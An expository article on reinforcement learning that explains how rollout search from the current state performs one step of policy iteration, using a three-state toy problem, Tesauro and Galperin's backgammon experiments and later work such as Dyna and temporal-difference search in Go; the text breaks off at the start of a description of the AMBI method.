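# Decision-time planning and policy iteration: how search with a learned model improves a policy at the current state

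## Policies, values, learned models and policy iteration

In decision-time planning, an agent such as a game program or a robot controller uses a model of its environment to look ahead from its current state, picks an action, and looks ahead afresh at the next decision. Policy iteration improves a policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, in all states at once. It goes back to work published by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960. Under certain conditions, a search from the current state does the same thing as one step of policy iteration restricted to that state. These conditions affect whether an agent that searches will behave like one that trained in advance.

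A chess player can think at the board or train between games. At the board, they work through continuations of the current position, and most of that work has no further use once they have moved. Training changes how they judge positions in general, and so what they will play in thousands of positions they have never met. Bertsekas (2024) draws a similar distinction for chess programs in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*. Off-line training teaches a program to evaluate positions and find good moves in any of them, and on-line play is the method the program uses to pick its moves against an opponent in real time. Thinking at the board seems to change one move, and training a whole rule for choosing moves. To make that precise, we need a few definitions from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards.

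### States, policies and values

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, which *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) defines as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a distribution over starting states and a discount factor. The transition function p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s, and r(s,a,s′) is the reward for that step. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, neither depends on earlier states or actions.

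A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. If the policy always picks the same action in a state, that action is written π(s). The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 1 there is no discounting, which makes sense when every episode ends.

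The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of discounted rewards from that state onwards:

v_π(s) = E_π[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

The action value q_π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first, whether or not π would choose it, and follows π from then on.

Values satisfy a recursive relation, Bellman's equation. The value of a state is the average of its action values, and each action value is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

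v_π(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) q_π(s,a)

q_π(s,a) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v_π(s′) ]

With finitely many states this is a system of linear equations, one for each state, and a computer can solve it directly or by repeated substitution. The values v∗ of an optimal policy, one that does at least as well as any other from every state, satisfy a version with a maximum in place of the average:

v∗(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v∗(s′) ]

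A toy problem with three states, A, B and C, illustrates the definitions. There is no discounting, and episodes start in A. The action "stop" ends the episode with a reward of 4 in A, 3 in B and 0 in C. The action "go" leads from A to B and from B to C with no reward, and in C it ends the episode with a reward of 10. If the agent's policy is always to stop, the values of A, B and C are 4, 3 and 0. The action value of "go" in A is 3, because the agent would move to B and then follow its policy and stop there. This action value does not include the reward of 10 that the agent would get by choosing "go" in every state.

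### The policy improvement theorem

Action values under an old policy are still enough to find a better one. Take two policies π and π′, and suppose that in every state it is at least as good to let π′ choose the next action, and then return to π, as to follow π throughout:

Σ_a π′(a|s) q_π(s,a) ≥ v_π(s) for every state s

Then always following π′ is at least as good as following π from every state, so v_π′(s) ≥ v_π(s) for all s. If the condition holds strictly in some state, π′ is strictly better than π from that state.

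The proof that Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Dynamic Programming* of their textbook, give for this theorem unrolls the condition one step at a time. Written out with Bellman's equation, the condition becomes

v_π(s) ≤ E_π′[ r₀ + γ v_π(s₁) | s₀ = s ]

The same inequality holds at the next state s₁, so one can replace v_π(s₁) by something at least as large:

v_π(s) ≤ E_π′[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ² v_π(s₂) | s₀ = s ]

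After n replacements, the right-hand side contains n rewards the agent earns under π′, plus a remainder γⁿ v_π(sₙ). The remainder goes to zero as n grows, either because γ is below 1 or because the episode ends, so the right-hand side converges to v_π′(s).

As a special case, suppose π′ agrees with π everywhere except in a single state s, where it takes an action a with q_π(s,a) > v_π(s). The theorem's condition holds with equality in all other states, so π′ is better than π in s and no worse anywhere else. This is slightly surprising because q_π(s,a) measures the effect of taking a once, while π′ takes a on every visit to s.

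### Policy iteration and value iteration

Policy iteration applies the theorem repeatedly by alternating two steps. The evaluation step computes the values of the current policy. The improvement step makes a new policy that is greedy with respect to those values, meaning that in every state it takes an action with the highest action value. The greedy policy meets the condition of the theorem by construction. In the three-state example, starting from the policy that always stops, the process runs as follows.

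| Improvements so far | Action in A | Action in B | Action in C | Values of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | stop | stop | stop | 4, 3, 0 |
| 1 | stop | stop | go | 4, 3, 10 |
| 2 | stop | go | go | 4, 10, 10 |
| 3 | go | go | go | 10, 10, 10 |

Each round extends the effect of the reward in C back by one state. After the first two improvements, an agent that starts in A would behave exactly as before, even though its policy would have improved in B and C.

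Policy iteration must end, because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies and each round gives a strictly better one until no improvement is possible. The final policy is greedy with respect to its own values, so those values satisfy the equation for v∗ and the policy is optimal. It often takes only a few rounds. Sutton and Barto give the example of a car rental firm with two branches, each holding up to 20 cars, whose manager decides every night how many cars to move between them. Starting from the policy of never moving any, policy iteration reached the optimum after four improvements.

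Full evaluation in each round can be expensive. Value iteration cuts it short: it keeps an estimate of the value of every state and, in each sweep, replaces all of them using

v_new(s) = max_a Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) [ r(s,a,s′) + γ v_old(s′) ]

Value iteration combines policy improvement (the maximum) with a single sweep of policy evaluation. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that each sweep multiplies the largest error in the estimates by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, 44 sweeps reduce this error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

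Both procedures, as described so far, go through every state, which is infeasible for large problems. Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ states, so a single sweep at a million updates a second would take about three million years. Asynchronous methods instead update one state at a time, in any order, using the current estimates for the other states. With discounting, asynchronous value iteration still converges to v∗ as long as it keeps updating every state. The order can matter a great deal. In the three-state example, updating C, then B, then A gives the optimal values in one pass. But if we start from the values of the always-stop policy and update only A, nothing changes, because the estimate for B stays at 3 and stopping in A gives a reward of 4.

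An agent can also update only the states it visits, as in real-time dynamic programming. At each step, it applies the value-iteration update to the current state and takes the greedy action. Sutton and Barto compared this method with ordinary value iteration on a simulated racetrack with 9,115 reachable states, of which only 599 lie on optimal routes. Ordinary value iteration needed 252,784 updates to converge, while real-time dynamic programming needed 127,600 and never updated about 290 of the states. Both produced policies that crossed the finish line in 14 to 15 steps on average.

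For problems of reaching a goal at least cost, Barto, Bradtke and Singh proved in 1995 that the method finds a policy that is optimal on all the states that matter, even if it neglects others. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the initial estimates be no lower than the true optimal values. Optimism helps because an agent in state A that believes B is worth 3 will stop and never find out otherwise, whereas one that starts by believing every state is worth 10 will go to B.

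### Learned models

All these computations use the transition probabilities and rewards. A chess program can get them from the rules of the game, but most agents have to estimate them. A learned model is a function fitted to experience that predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. According to Moerland and colleagues, a model differs from the real environment in that it gives the agent reversible access. The agent can query a model about any state and action, in any order, as often as it likes, whereas in the real environment it must continue from wherever its last action left it.

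Fitting a model is ordinary supervised learning. The data are records of transitions: the agent was in this state, took this action, received this reward and ended up there. With few states, counting is enough. If n(s,a) is the number of times the agent took a in s, and n(s,a,s′) the number of times it then arrived in s′, the estimate is

p̂(s′|s,a) = n(s,a,s′) / n(s,a)

With many states, most of these counts would be zero, so one instead trains a neural network or another flexible function, adjusting its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to the recorded transitions. Such a function also makes predictions for states and actions the agent has never tried. Some models return every possible outcome with its probability, while others only produce one sample outcome at a time and are often much easier to build. For example, simulating a roll of twelve dice takes a few lines of code,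 but calculating the probability of every total takes more work.

The theorem above still holds when p̂ replaces p, but it then guarantees an improvement in the modelled environment. That improvement carries over to the real environment only so far as the model is accurate.

### Planning in advance and planning at the decision

In background planning, an agent uses its model between decisions to improve a stored policy or value function. In decision-time planning, or search, the agent starts planning with the model only after it knows the current state, and it outputs an action for that state.

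Dyna is the classic example of background planning. *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) describes an agent in which "no planning intervenes between perception and action". Dyna-Q, the version that Sutton and Barto present, keeps a table Q(s,a) of estimated action values. After each real step, it moves the entry for that state and action towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It also records the transition in its model. Then it picks n earlier state-action pairs at random, looks up the resulting reward and next state in the model, and applies the same update to each pair.

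Planning sped up learning in a small maze with 47 states, where the only reward is at the goal. Without planning, the agent took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With five planning steps per real step it took about five episodes, and with fifty it took three. The agent without planning learns only one more step of the route per episode, counting back from the goal, while the planning agent keeps updating the values of states further back from the goal even as it wanders near the start.

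Model predictive control, which comes from engineering, is the standard example on the other side. The controller plans a few steps ahead from the current state, takes only the first action of the plan, observes where it ends up, and plans again. In its common form it searches for the sequence of d actions that maximises

E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(d−1) + v̂(s_d) ]

where the model supplies the predicted states and rewards, and v̂ is a terminal value, an estimate of the remaining reward at the point where the plan stops. A crude way to search is to try many random sequences in the model and keep the best. Bertsekas points out that the design closely resembles that of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go.

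Planning a fixed sequence of actions can lead to a worse choice when outcomes are uncertain, even if the controller replans after every step. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going down first leads to a certain reward of 20. Going up first leads by chance to one of two states. In each state, one second move gives a reward of 30 and the other gives nothing, but the better move differs between the states. Any fixed plan that starts with "up" therefore earns 15 on average, so the controller goes down. A planner that lets its second move depend on the state it reaches would go up and earn 30 every time. Model predictive control is therefore best suited to models that are deterministic or nearly so.

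In practice, the choice between planning in advance and planning on the spot depends mostly on how much time the agent has to act. Sutton and Barto observe that a chess program may have seconds or minutes for each move and can spend them planning from the current position. An agent that must respond at once is generally better off with a policy computed beforehand. For large problems, however, such a policy has to be represented by an approximating function, and *Planning by Incremental Dynamic Programming* (1991) already identifies the limits of what supervised learning could then fit as a significant weakness of the approach. The two kinds of planning can also be combined. In *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertsekas (2022) tells students that after approximate policy iteration one can play the last policy directly or, "much more effectively", use the trained policy or its value estimates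 in a lookahead search.

We can now answer the question about the chess player more exactly. Training changes a stored policy, which the agent can use in any state without searching. Search leaves the stored policy unchanged, and the agent usually discards the search results after each move. Yet an agent that searches at every decision also has a policy in the formal sense, because its search would return an action, or a distribution over actions, in each state it could encounter. This search policy need not be stored in any table or network, but it still has values, which we can compare with those of the base policy from which the search started.

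## Search at a decision as one step of policy iteration

The simplest way to get a search policy from a base policy is to try each action in the model and see how the base policy would do afterwards. Researchers call this method Monte Carlo search or rollout. The agent needs a model that can produce sample outcomes, and a base policy π that it can run inside the model. In state s, it does the following:

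1. In the model, take one of the available actions, a.
2. Let π choose every later action until the simulated episode ends, and add up the discounted rewards.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 N times for the same action and average the totals. Call the average q̂(s,a).
4. Do the same for each of the other actions.
5. In the real environment, take the action with the highest average. In the next state, start again from step 1.

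If the model and the base policy are both deterministic, one simulation per action is enough. The search only needs π to supply an action in each simulated state, so π can be a neural network, a hand-written rule or even random play.

Each total from step 2 is a sample of the reward the agent gets by taking a first and following π from then on. The expected value of that reward is q_π(s,a), by definition. With enough simulations, the search therefore picks

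π′(s) = argmax_a q_π(s,a)

which is the action with the highest action value under the base policy. This is also the improvement step of policy iteration. Policy iteration applies the formula in every state, while the search applies it only in s. The search can leave out the other states because the formula for s uses the old policy's action values in s and nothing about the new policy. It would not matter in what order a program went through the states, or whether it ever finished. In asynchronous value iteration the order does matter, because each update changes the estimates that later updates use.

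The two methods also get their action values differently. Textbook policy iteration solves for the values of all states together. A search needs only the values of the actions in the current state, for example 20 values if there are 20 actions, and it estimates them by sampling.

### The search in three states

In the three-state example, the reward of 10 comes from choosing "go" in C. Suppose the base policy always stops and the agent is in A. Simulating "stop" gives 4. Simulating "go" takes the agent to B, where the base policy stops, for a total of 3. So the search selects "stop" in A, as the first round of policy iteration did. The first row of the table gives the same calculation for B and C. The other two rows repeat it, each using the policy that results from the previous row as the base policy.

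| Base policy in A, B, C | Totals in A (stop, go) | Totals in B (stop, go) | Totals in C (stop, go) | Search policy in A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop, stop, stop | 4, 3 | 3, 0 | 0, 10 | stop, stop, go |
| stop, stop, go | 4, 3 | 3, 10 | 0, 10 | stop, go, go |
| stop, go, go | 4, 10 | 3, 10 | 0, 10 | go, go, go |

The last column matches the policies that policy iteration went through. The action changes first in C, then in B, then in A.

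The same pattern appears in any deterministic problem with a fixed number of stages. *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that policy iteration on a problem with N stages reaches an optimal policy within N rounds, with the last stage becoming optimal first. The value of the final action does not depend on any later choice, so the first improvement gets that action right in every state. The second improvement then uses correct values for the final stage to get the second-to-last action right, and so on back to the first stage.

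More simulations would not help the agent in A, because its totals of 4 and 3 are already exact. To find the reward of 10, it would need a better base policy or a deeper search that compares whole sequences of actions.

### Tesauro and Galperin's backgammon experiments

The toy problem doesn't show how much one improvement helps in a problem of realistic size. Tesauro and Galperin (1996) tested this in backgammon in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. The game suits the method because both players see the whole board and a program can simulate the dice perfectly. Backgammon players already used the word "rollout" for playing a position out many times with different dice rolls to estimate its value. Tesauro and Galperin's program did this during the game for each candidate move, with the base policy playing both sides. A simulated win scored 1, 2 or 3 points, depending on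 the kind of win, and a loss scored the corresponding negative points.

The method required a lot of computation for its time. A typical position offers about 20 legal moves, and the best ones often differ by only about 0.01 points, so telling them apart takes 10,000 or more simulated games per move. Tesauro and Galperin reduced the computation by dropping a move once the statistics showed that it was unlikely to be the best, or too close to the best for the choice to matter. Each decision still took tens of thousands of simulated games. Each game lasted another 25 to 30 turns, so the base policy made about a million choices for one real move. Human tournament players take about 10 seconds per move. To keep that pace, they ran the simulations in parallel on IBM supercomputers, typically on 16 to 32 processors.

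They started from base players of very different strength. The weakest moved at random. Three were linear networks trained on expert moves, one with random noise added to weaken it. The last two were larger networks trained through self-play, including Tesauro's own program, TD-Gammon 2.1, which played at a strong advanced level without looking ahead.

Tesauro and Galperin graded the players on about 800 test positions in which TD-Gammon had already rolled out every legal move. A player's error is the average number of points it loses per decision compared with the best move.

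| Base player | Error without search | Error with search | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.330 | 0.131 | 2.5 |
| Linear network with noise | 0.0665 | 0.0175 | 3.8 |
| Linear network | 0.040 | 0.0124 | 3.2 |
| Linear network with extra features | 0.0291 | 0.00749 | 3.9 |
| Self-play network, 10 hidden units | 0.0152 | 0.00318 | 4.8 |
| TD-Gammon 2.1, 80 hidden units | 0.0120 | 0.00181 | 6.6 |

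Results were similar in full games. Without search, the three linear networks lost to TD-Gammon by 0.32 to 0.65 points per game. With search, two of them played about as well as TD-Gammon, and the one with extra features beat it by 0.04 points per game. One round of policy improvement at each move therefore let a network that played like a human beginner compete evenly with a far better network that did not search.

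The two self-play networks were at least a hundred times slower than the linear ones, too slow to play every simulated game to the end. Tesauro and Galperin therefore used truncated rollouts for them, which stop after 7 or 11 steps and use the network's own estimate of the position reached as the terminal value. Even so, the most thorough version with TD-Gammon took 65 seconds per move. A quicker one took 18 seconds and had an error of 0.00269. They estimated that the best human players would have an error between 0.005 and 0.006 on the same test. They also warned that the result for TD-Gammon was somewhat suspect, because the same network had produced the data used to score it.

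They wrote that the algorithm "basically implements a single step of policy iteration". The size of the gain surprised them, since the theory guarantees an improvement but not its size. They noticed that stronger base players tended to gain by a larger factor, though the trend is rough, as the noisy linear network gained more than the same network without noise. They suggested that the trend might reflect the fast convergence of policy iteration, an idea that Bertsekas later developed by comparing the step to Newton's method.

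The policy improvement theorem covers only part of this result. The simulated opponent follows the base policy, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only against an opponent who plays that way. TD-Gammon did not play like the linear networks, and the theorem allows for a search that does better against a weak opponent and worse against a strong one. The evidence that the gains carried over to TD-Gammon is experimental.

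### Update equivalence

*The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (Sokota, Farina and colleagues, 2023) turns Tesauro and Galperin's remark into a definition that also covers learning algorithms other than policy iteration. Suppose a learning algorithm that plays policy π_t on iteration t would play π_{t+1} on the next. A search is update equivalent to that algorithm if, with π_t as its base policy, it plays each action with the same probability as π_{t+1}. This must hold for every policy π_t and every decision point.

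The definition compares only what the two algorithms play, not how they compute it. They must agree for every base policy, so a search that agrees with the learner for only one policy does not qualify.

Sokota and colleagues then give a recipe for building such a search. It works for any learner whose update depends only on the current policy's probabilities and action values at the decision point. We can write this update as a function U, which takes those probabilities and values and returns new probabilities. The search goes through these steps:

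1. Sample a full history of the game that fits what the player has observed. In a game like backgammon, where nothing is hidden, this is just the current position.
2. For each action, simulate taking it and then following the base policy to the end, and add the total to a running average for that action.
3. Repeat until the time runs out.
4. Apply U to the base policy's probabilities and the averages, and play according to the result.

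For policy iteration, U puts all the probability on the highest-value action, and the procedure becomes Monte Carlo search. With other choices of U, the search moves only part of the way from the base policy towards the better actions.

With a finite number of simulations, the averages are noisy, so the match is only approximate. Sokota and colleagues prove that if U is continuous, the search's output converges in probability to U(π(s), q_π(s)), the learner's next policy at that decision point, as the number of simulations grows.

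The proof uses the law of large numbers, which implies that each average q̂(s,a) converges in probability to the true action value q_π(s,a). Because U is continuous, for any tolerance ε there is a δ such that averages within δ of the true values give an output within ε of the learner's. The probability that all the averages are within δ goes to one, so the probability that the output is within ε does too.

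Policy iteration does not quite meet the condition, because its U is not continuous when two actions tie. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 5 and all others are worth less. However many simulations the agent runs, noise will keep switching the search's choice between the two. This doesn't reduce the agent's reward, since both actions are greedy and the improvement theorem allows either. If there is a single best action, let Δ be the gap between its value and the second-best value. Once every average stays less than Δ/2 from its true value, the search keeps picking the best action.

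The number of simulations needed depends on the size of the gap. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so resolving a gap half as large takes four times as many simulations. This is why comparing backgammon moves 0.01 points apart took so many.

According to Sokota and colleagues, Monte Carlo search with enough computation inherits the desirable properties of policy iteration, including convergence to an optimal policy in problems with a single agent. This holds when the search is repeated and each search policy becomes the next base policy. An agent that keeps the same base policy gets only the first improvement, no matter how many times it searches. In the three-state example, such an agent would stop in A in every episode and receive a reward of 4.

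This idea has since guided the design of Ataraxos, a strong game program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). Ataraxos trains a network through self-play and then searches at each move. Because the search step imitates the updates used in self-play training, it has the same improvement properties.

### A policy computed on demand

The search policy is defined at every state, although the agent computes it only at the states it meets. Similarly, a pocket calculator can find the square root of any number on its display, but it stores no list of roots and computes only the ones someone asks for.

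Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, but a player makes perhaps 25 or 30 decisions in a game. The search policy of Tesauro and Galperin's program defines an action for every position, apart from the effects of noise in the simulations. Bertsekas (2021), in *On-Line Policy Iteration for Infinite Horizon Dynamic Programming*, describes the rollout policy as the one that policy iteration would produce from the base policy in its first iteration. The agent's moves alone would not reveal whether it had looked them up in a table filled in beforehand by policy iteration or computed each one when it was needed.

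This holds only if the agent searches at each step. If it searched only in its first state and then followed the base policy, its expected return would be max_a q_π(s,a), as its simulations predicted. Searching again in every later state yields at least that much, and often more, because the agent can improve on the base policy each time.

The simulations leave out these later improvements because they use the base policy for every choice after the first. In state B of the three-state example, with a base policy that always stops, the search values "go" at 0 because the simulated agent arrives in C and stops there. But if the real agent moved to C, it would search again, find the reward of 10 and take it. The agent in B therefore takes 3 when "go" would have earned it 10. A second round of policy iteration corrects the mistake by evaluating the improved policy.

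### The guarantee and its conditions

Such misjudgements make the search policy worse than it could be, but they cannot make it worse than the base policy. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2019) states that, in problems with a fixed number of stages, the rollout policy does at least as well as its base policy from every state and at every stage. This follows from the policy improvement theorem, and one can also prove it directly by working backwards from the last stage.

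After the last stage there are no decisions left, so the two policies have equal values. Now suppose that the guarantee holds from the next stage onwards. Write π̃ for the rollout policy, s for the current state, and r and s′ for the reward and next state after the action that π̃ chooses. Without discounting,

v_π̃(s) = E[ r + v_π̃(s′) ] ≥ E[ r + v_π(s′) ] = max_a q_π(s,a) ≥ v_π(s)

The first inequality uses the assumption about the next stage. The equality after it holds because the search picks the action with the highest action value. The last inequality holds because the base policy's choice is among the candidates. So the guarantee also holds at the current stage, and repeating the argument extends it back to the first stage. If the base policy is already optimal, all the inequalities become equalities and the search policy is optimal as well.

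The last step of the proof only requires the search to find an action at least as good as the base policy's choice. This matters when there are too many actions to try. Bertsekas gives the example of a team of spiders chasing a fly on a grid, where each spider has up to five moves, so ten spiders can have nearly ten million joint moves. The search can instead choose a move for one spider at a time, assuming that spiders with a chosen move will make it and that the rest will follow the base policy. This takes at most 50 evaluations, and Bertsekas proves that the result is still no worse than the base policy. However, if no spider can do better by changing its move alone, the search finds no improvement, even when two spiders could do better by changing their moves together.

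The proof also assumes that the base is a policy in the strict sense, meaning that how it acts in a state does not depend on where the simulation began. Many practical planning methods lack this property. Suppose a planner started in A in the three-state example returns the plan "go, go, go" for a reward of 10, but returns "stop" when started in B. A rollout in A would compare 4 for stopping with 3 for going to B and running the planner from there. It would stop and earn 4, although following the original plan would have earned 10. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) notes that such failures are easy to construct. It proves the guarantee for planners that meet a condition called sequential improvement, which requires, roughly, that restarting the planner partway through does not give a worse result than continuing the earlier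 plan. An agent can also avoid these failures by remembering the best complete plan found so far and switching only to a better one.

The proof also assumes that the action values are exact. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) notes that sampled values are good enough if there are enough samples. Truncated rollouts are less safe, because the terminal value may be wrong and more samples won't correct it. *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (2024), which uses rollout to find likely sequences of words, notes that a truncated rollout can do worse than its base policy, but that the known examples are artificial and such cases seem to be rare in practice. The backgammon results are consistent with this, since truncation made the larger networks' play fast enough to be practical and still cut their errors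 by a factor of 3.5 or more. The simulations must also follow the real probabilities, which is easy with dice and much harder with a learned model.

Even when every condition holds, the agent gets only one round of policy iteration. It could get a second by using its search policy as the base for another search, but then every simulated choice would require a full search. In Tesauro and Galperin's setting, a decision takes about a million simulated choices and ten seconds. If each simulated choice also took ten seconds, one move would take nearly four months. *Algorithms and Bounds for Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* makes the general point that without a compact way to represent the rollout policy, further rounds require deeper and deeper tree searches.

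The alternative is to store what the search finds. Bertsekas's 2021 algorithm writes each improved action into the base policy as the agent acts, so that later searches start from a better policy. Li and colleagues instead let the agent complete an episode with search, then fit a new policy to the path it took. For deterministic problems that always begin in the same state, they prove that the new policy is no worse than the old one from that state, provided it reproduces the path exactly. They also give an example where the guarantee fails without this condition. The search finds the best path, with a cost of 15 instead of the base policy's 20, but the fitted policy leaves that path at the second state.

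## What makes an improvement local

Researchers use "local" for several different properties of a policy improvement, often more than one at a time. The improvement from a rollout can be called local because it changes what the agent does in its current state and leaves the base policy alone everywhere else. Springenberg, Heess and colleagues (2020), in *Local Search for Policy Iteration in Continuous Control*, describe their method as "local, regularized, policy improvement". It searches ahead from one state at a time and also penalises the new policy for moving far from the old one. They used the search to train a network, which keeps the results, and to choose actions, where the results serve a single decision.

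### Four properties

An improvement can be local in any of these ways:

- It has a local objective if it counts only the return from the current state.
- It uses local computation if it spends its effort only on states that the agent could reach from the current one.
- It gives a temporary result if the agent discards the result after acting.
- It makes a small change if the new policy stays close to the old one.

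Rollout has the first three properties, but each of the four can occur alone.

The usual objective in reinforcement learning is a policy's average value over the states in which episodes start. A local objective replaces this average with the policy's value at the current state. In the three-state example, episodes start in A, so a policy of stopping in A and going in B and C scores 4, no better than always stopping. But once an agent has reached B, perhaps through an exploratory move, the same policy is worth 10 and always stopping is worth 3.

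A route planner that works backwards from the destination has a local objective, to find the best route from the driver's current position, but its computation is not local. In a town with one-way streets, it may examine many streets that lead to the destination but that the driver cannot reach. It can also save the distances it finds for later trips, and it may send the driver on a completely different route from last time.

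Real-time dynamic programming uses local computation but lacks the other properties. On the racetrack, it updated only the states the car visited, but it kept all the values and was meant to find a good policy from every starting position. A program could have only the temporary result if it ran value iteration over all states before every move, played one action and erased the table, though this would waste a lot of work.

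Ordinary training often makes only small changes to a policy. MPO, an existing algorithm that uses no model, trains a permanent network on past experience and keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Springenberg and colleagues show that their method reduces to MPO when it looks ahead only one step. Rollout, however, can make very large changes. In state C of the three-state example, it replaces a policy that always stops with one that always goes, the largest change possible in one state.

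Springenberg and colleagues point out that a model's errors do not directly affect the stored policy if the agent uses the model only to choose actions and does not keep the search result. The errors can still affect the policy indirectly, because the agent's actions determine which data it later learns from.

### Planning and reinforcement learning

*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes planning from reinforcement learning by whether a method stores a local or a global solution. A local solution "temporarily stores solution estimates for a subset of all states", while a global solution permanently stores estimates for all of them. Planning methods use a model and store only a local solution, whereas reinforcement learning methods store a global solution and may or may not use a model.

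| | Uses a model | Stores a global solution |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | yes | no |
| Model-free reinforcement learning | no | yes |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | yes | yes |

The two criteria usually lead to the same classification, because an agent without the reversible access that a model gives cannot build up a temporary solution around one state. It has to store what it learns and wait until it returns to that state. The classifications differ for methods such as value iteration and AlphaZero, which have both a model and a global solution. Moerland and colleagues classify by storage, and count both methods as model-based reinforcement learning.

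Under this definition, a method that learns a model is not necessarily reinforcement learning. In their survey of model-based methods, Moerland and colleagues have a separate category for agents that learn a model and plan with it but never learn a policy or value function. A model predictive controller that tries random action sequences in a learned model belongs there. Adding a learned terminal value makes it model-based reinforcement learning, even though it still searches in much the same way at each decision. The classification therefore depends on more than how the agent searches.

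The definition of a local solution also combines how long the solution lasts with how many states it covers. A search tree is limited in both ways, since it contains only the states the search has visited and the agent usually deletes it after the move. Some of the methods below instead use the search to train a neural network or another function, which gives a value for every state even if the agent keeps it only briefly.

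### Value iteration and Dyna

Value iteration has none of the four properties, although it depends entirely on a model. When the agent is in B, updating A does nothing for the rest of the episode, because the agent cannot return to A. The update is still worthwhile if the agent will use the table in later episodes.

Dyna, the classic background planner, is less clear-cut. Moerland and colleagues contrast it with AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero. Between two real steps, Dyna might simulate 100 single transitions from 100 different states, whereas AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. But a programmer could easily make Dyna start all its simulations from the current state.

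Suppose a Dyna agent in A has a table with the action values of the always-stop policy, and each update replaces the old entry. It simulates a trip from A by choosing "go" three times. On the first trip, the value of "go" in B rises from 0 to 10, because the best action in C is worth 10. On a second trip, the value of "go" in A rises from 3 to 10. The agent now chooses "go" in A, and in later episodes it can do so without simulation.

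This version of Dyna computes locally but keeps the results permanently. Its objective isn't local either, because each update makes one table entry more accurate regardless of where the episode began. If the agent restored the old table after every decision, it would choose the same actions but have to repeat the simulated trips each time.

With a table, concentrating on states near the current one does not harm the others, because each state has its own entry. A network shares its parameters among all states, so if it is too small to be accurate everywhere, training it on nearby states can make it less accurate in others. Choosing where to compute then effectively changes the objective as well. The agent therefore has a reason to keep what it learns for the current situation separate from its general knowledge.

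### Temporal-difference search

Go programs faced this problem because the game has far too many positions to store in a table. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2012), in *Temporal-difference search in computer Go*, treat the rest of a game as a smaller game that has the same rules but always starts from the current position. Their program, RLGO, played on a 9 × 9 board and gave a weight to each of about a million patterns of stones, none larger than 3 × 3 points. To evaluate a move, it added the weights of the patterns on the board after the move and converted the total into a probability of winning.

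Before each move, the program adjusts the weights as follows:

1. Starting from the current position, it plays a simulated game against itself. It usually chooses the move with the highest value and sometimes a random one.
2. During the game, it compares its successive estimates. In the basic form of the method, the error is δ = r + Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a), the reward plus the value of the next move, minus the value of the move just made. It changes the weights to reduce this error.
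3. It repeats this until time runs out and then plays the move with the highest value.

Temporal-difference learning, which learns from the difference between successive estimates, is a standard way to train a value function in advance. Temporal-difference search does this during play. With the same kind of patterns, it was around 500 Elo points stronger than weights trained in advance on complete games of self-play, which corresponds to an expected score of about 95%. It also beat a basic Monte Carlo tree search that ran the same number of simulations. Such a search keeps a separate average for every position in its tree, so it can't apply what it learns about one position to similar ones.

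The earlier paper *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2008) helps explain the gain with an example from Go. Players normally consider a shape called the empty triangle bad, but in some positions it is a good move. A single weight for that pattern cannot be right in both cases. Training in advance produces a weight that reflects the general rule, but training from the current position can adjust it for an exception. A local objective helps here because the program's value function is too simple to be accurate in all positions. With a table large enough for every position, the best values for the current game would also be the best values in general, and focusing on the current position would only save time.

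The 2008 paper keeps the two kinds of knowledge separate in a design called Dyna-2. One set of weights θ learns from real experience, or from games of self-play before the match, and is permanent. A second set θ̄ learns from simulations that start at the current position. The search adds the two together:

Q̄(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ + φ̄(s,a)·θ̄

where φ and φ̄ list the patterns present after the move. The second term is a correction to the general value for the situation at hand. In matches against the program GnuGo, the permanent weights alone won just 5% of games. The temporary weights alone did slightly better than a standard tree search, and both sets together did better still.

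The program clears the temporary weights at the start of each game, not after each move, so each search during a game builds on the last. The 2012 method likewise starts each search from the weights that the previous one left. The temporary weights also give a value to every position, including ones that no simulation has reached. Because they are temporary but not limited to a subset of states, they fit neither of Moerland and colleagues' definitions exactly.

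### AMBI and the to-go problem

*AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) does the same with neural networks for simulated robots, and starts afresh at every decision. It defines the "to-go" problem at a state s as the original decision process, except that every episode starts in s. A policy's return in this problem is v_π(s), its value at s.

Since the to-go problem is itself a reinforcement learning problem, the agent can use a reinforcement learning algorithm to solve it. AMBI uses an actor-critic method. The actor is a policy network, and the critic is a network that estimates action values. The agent stores a general version of each, together with a learned model that predicts rewards and compressed descriptions z of future states. In the main experiments, it chose each action as follows:

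1. Copy the stored actor and critic.
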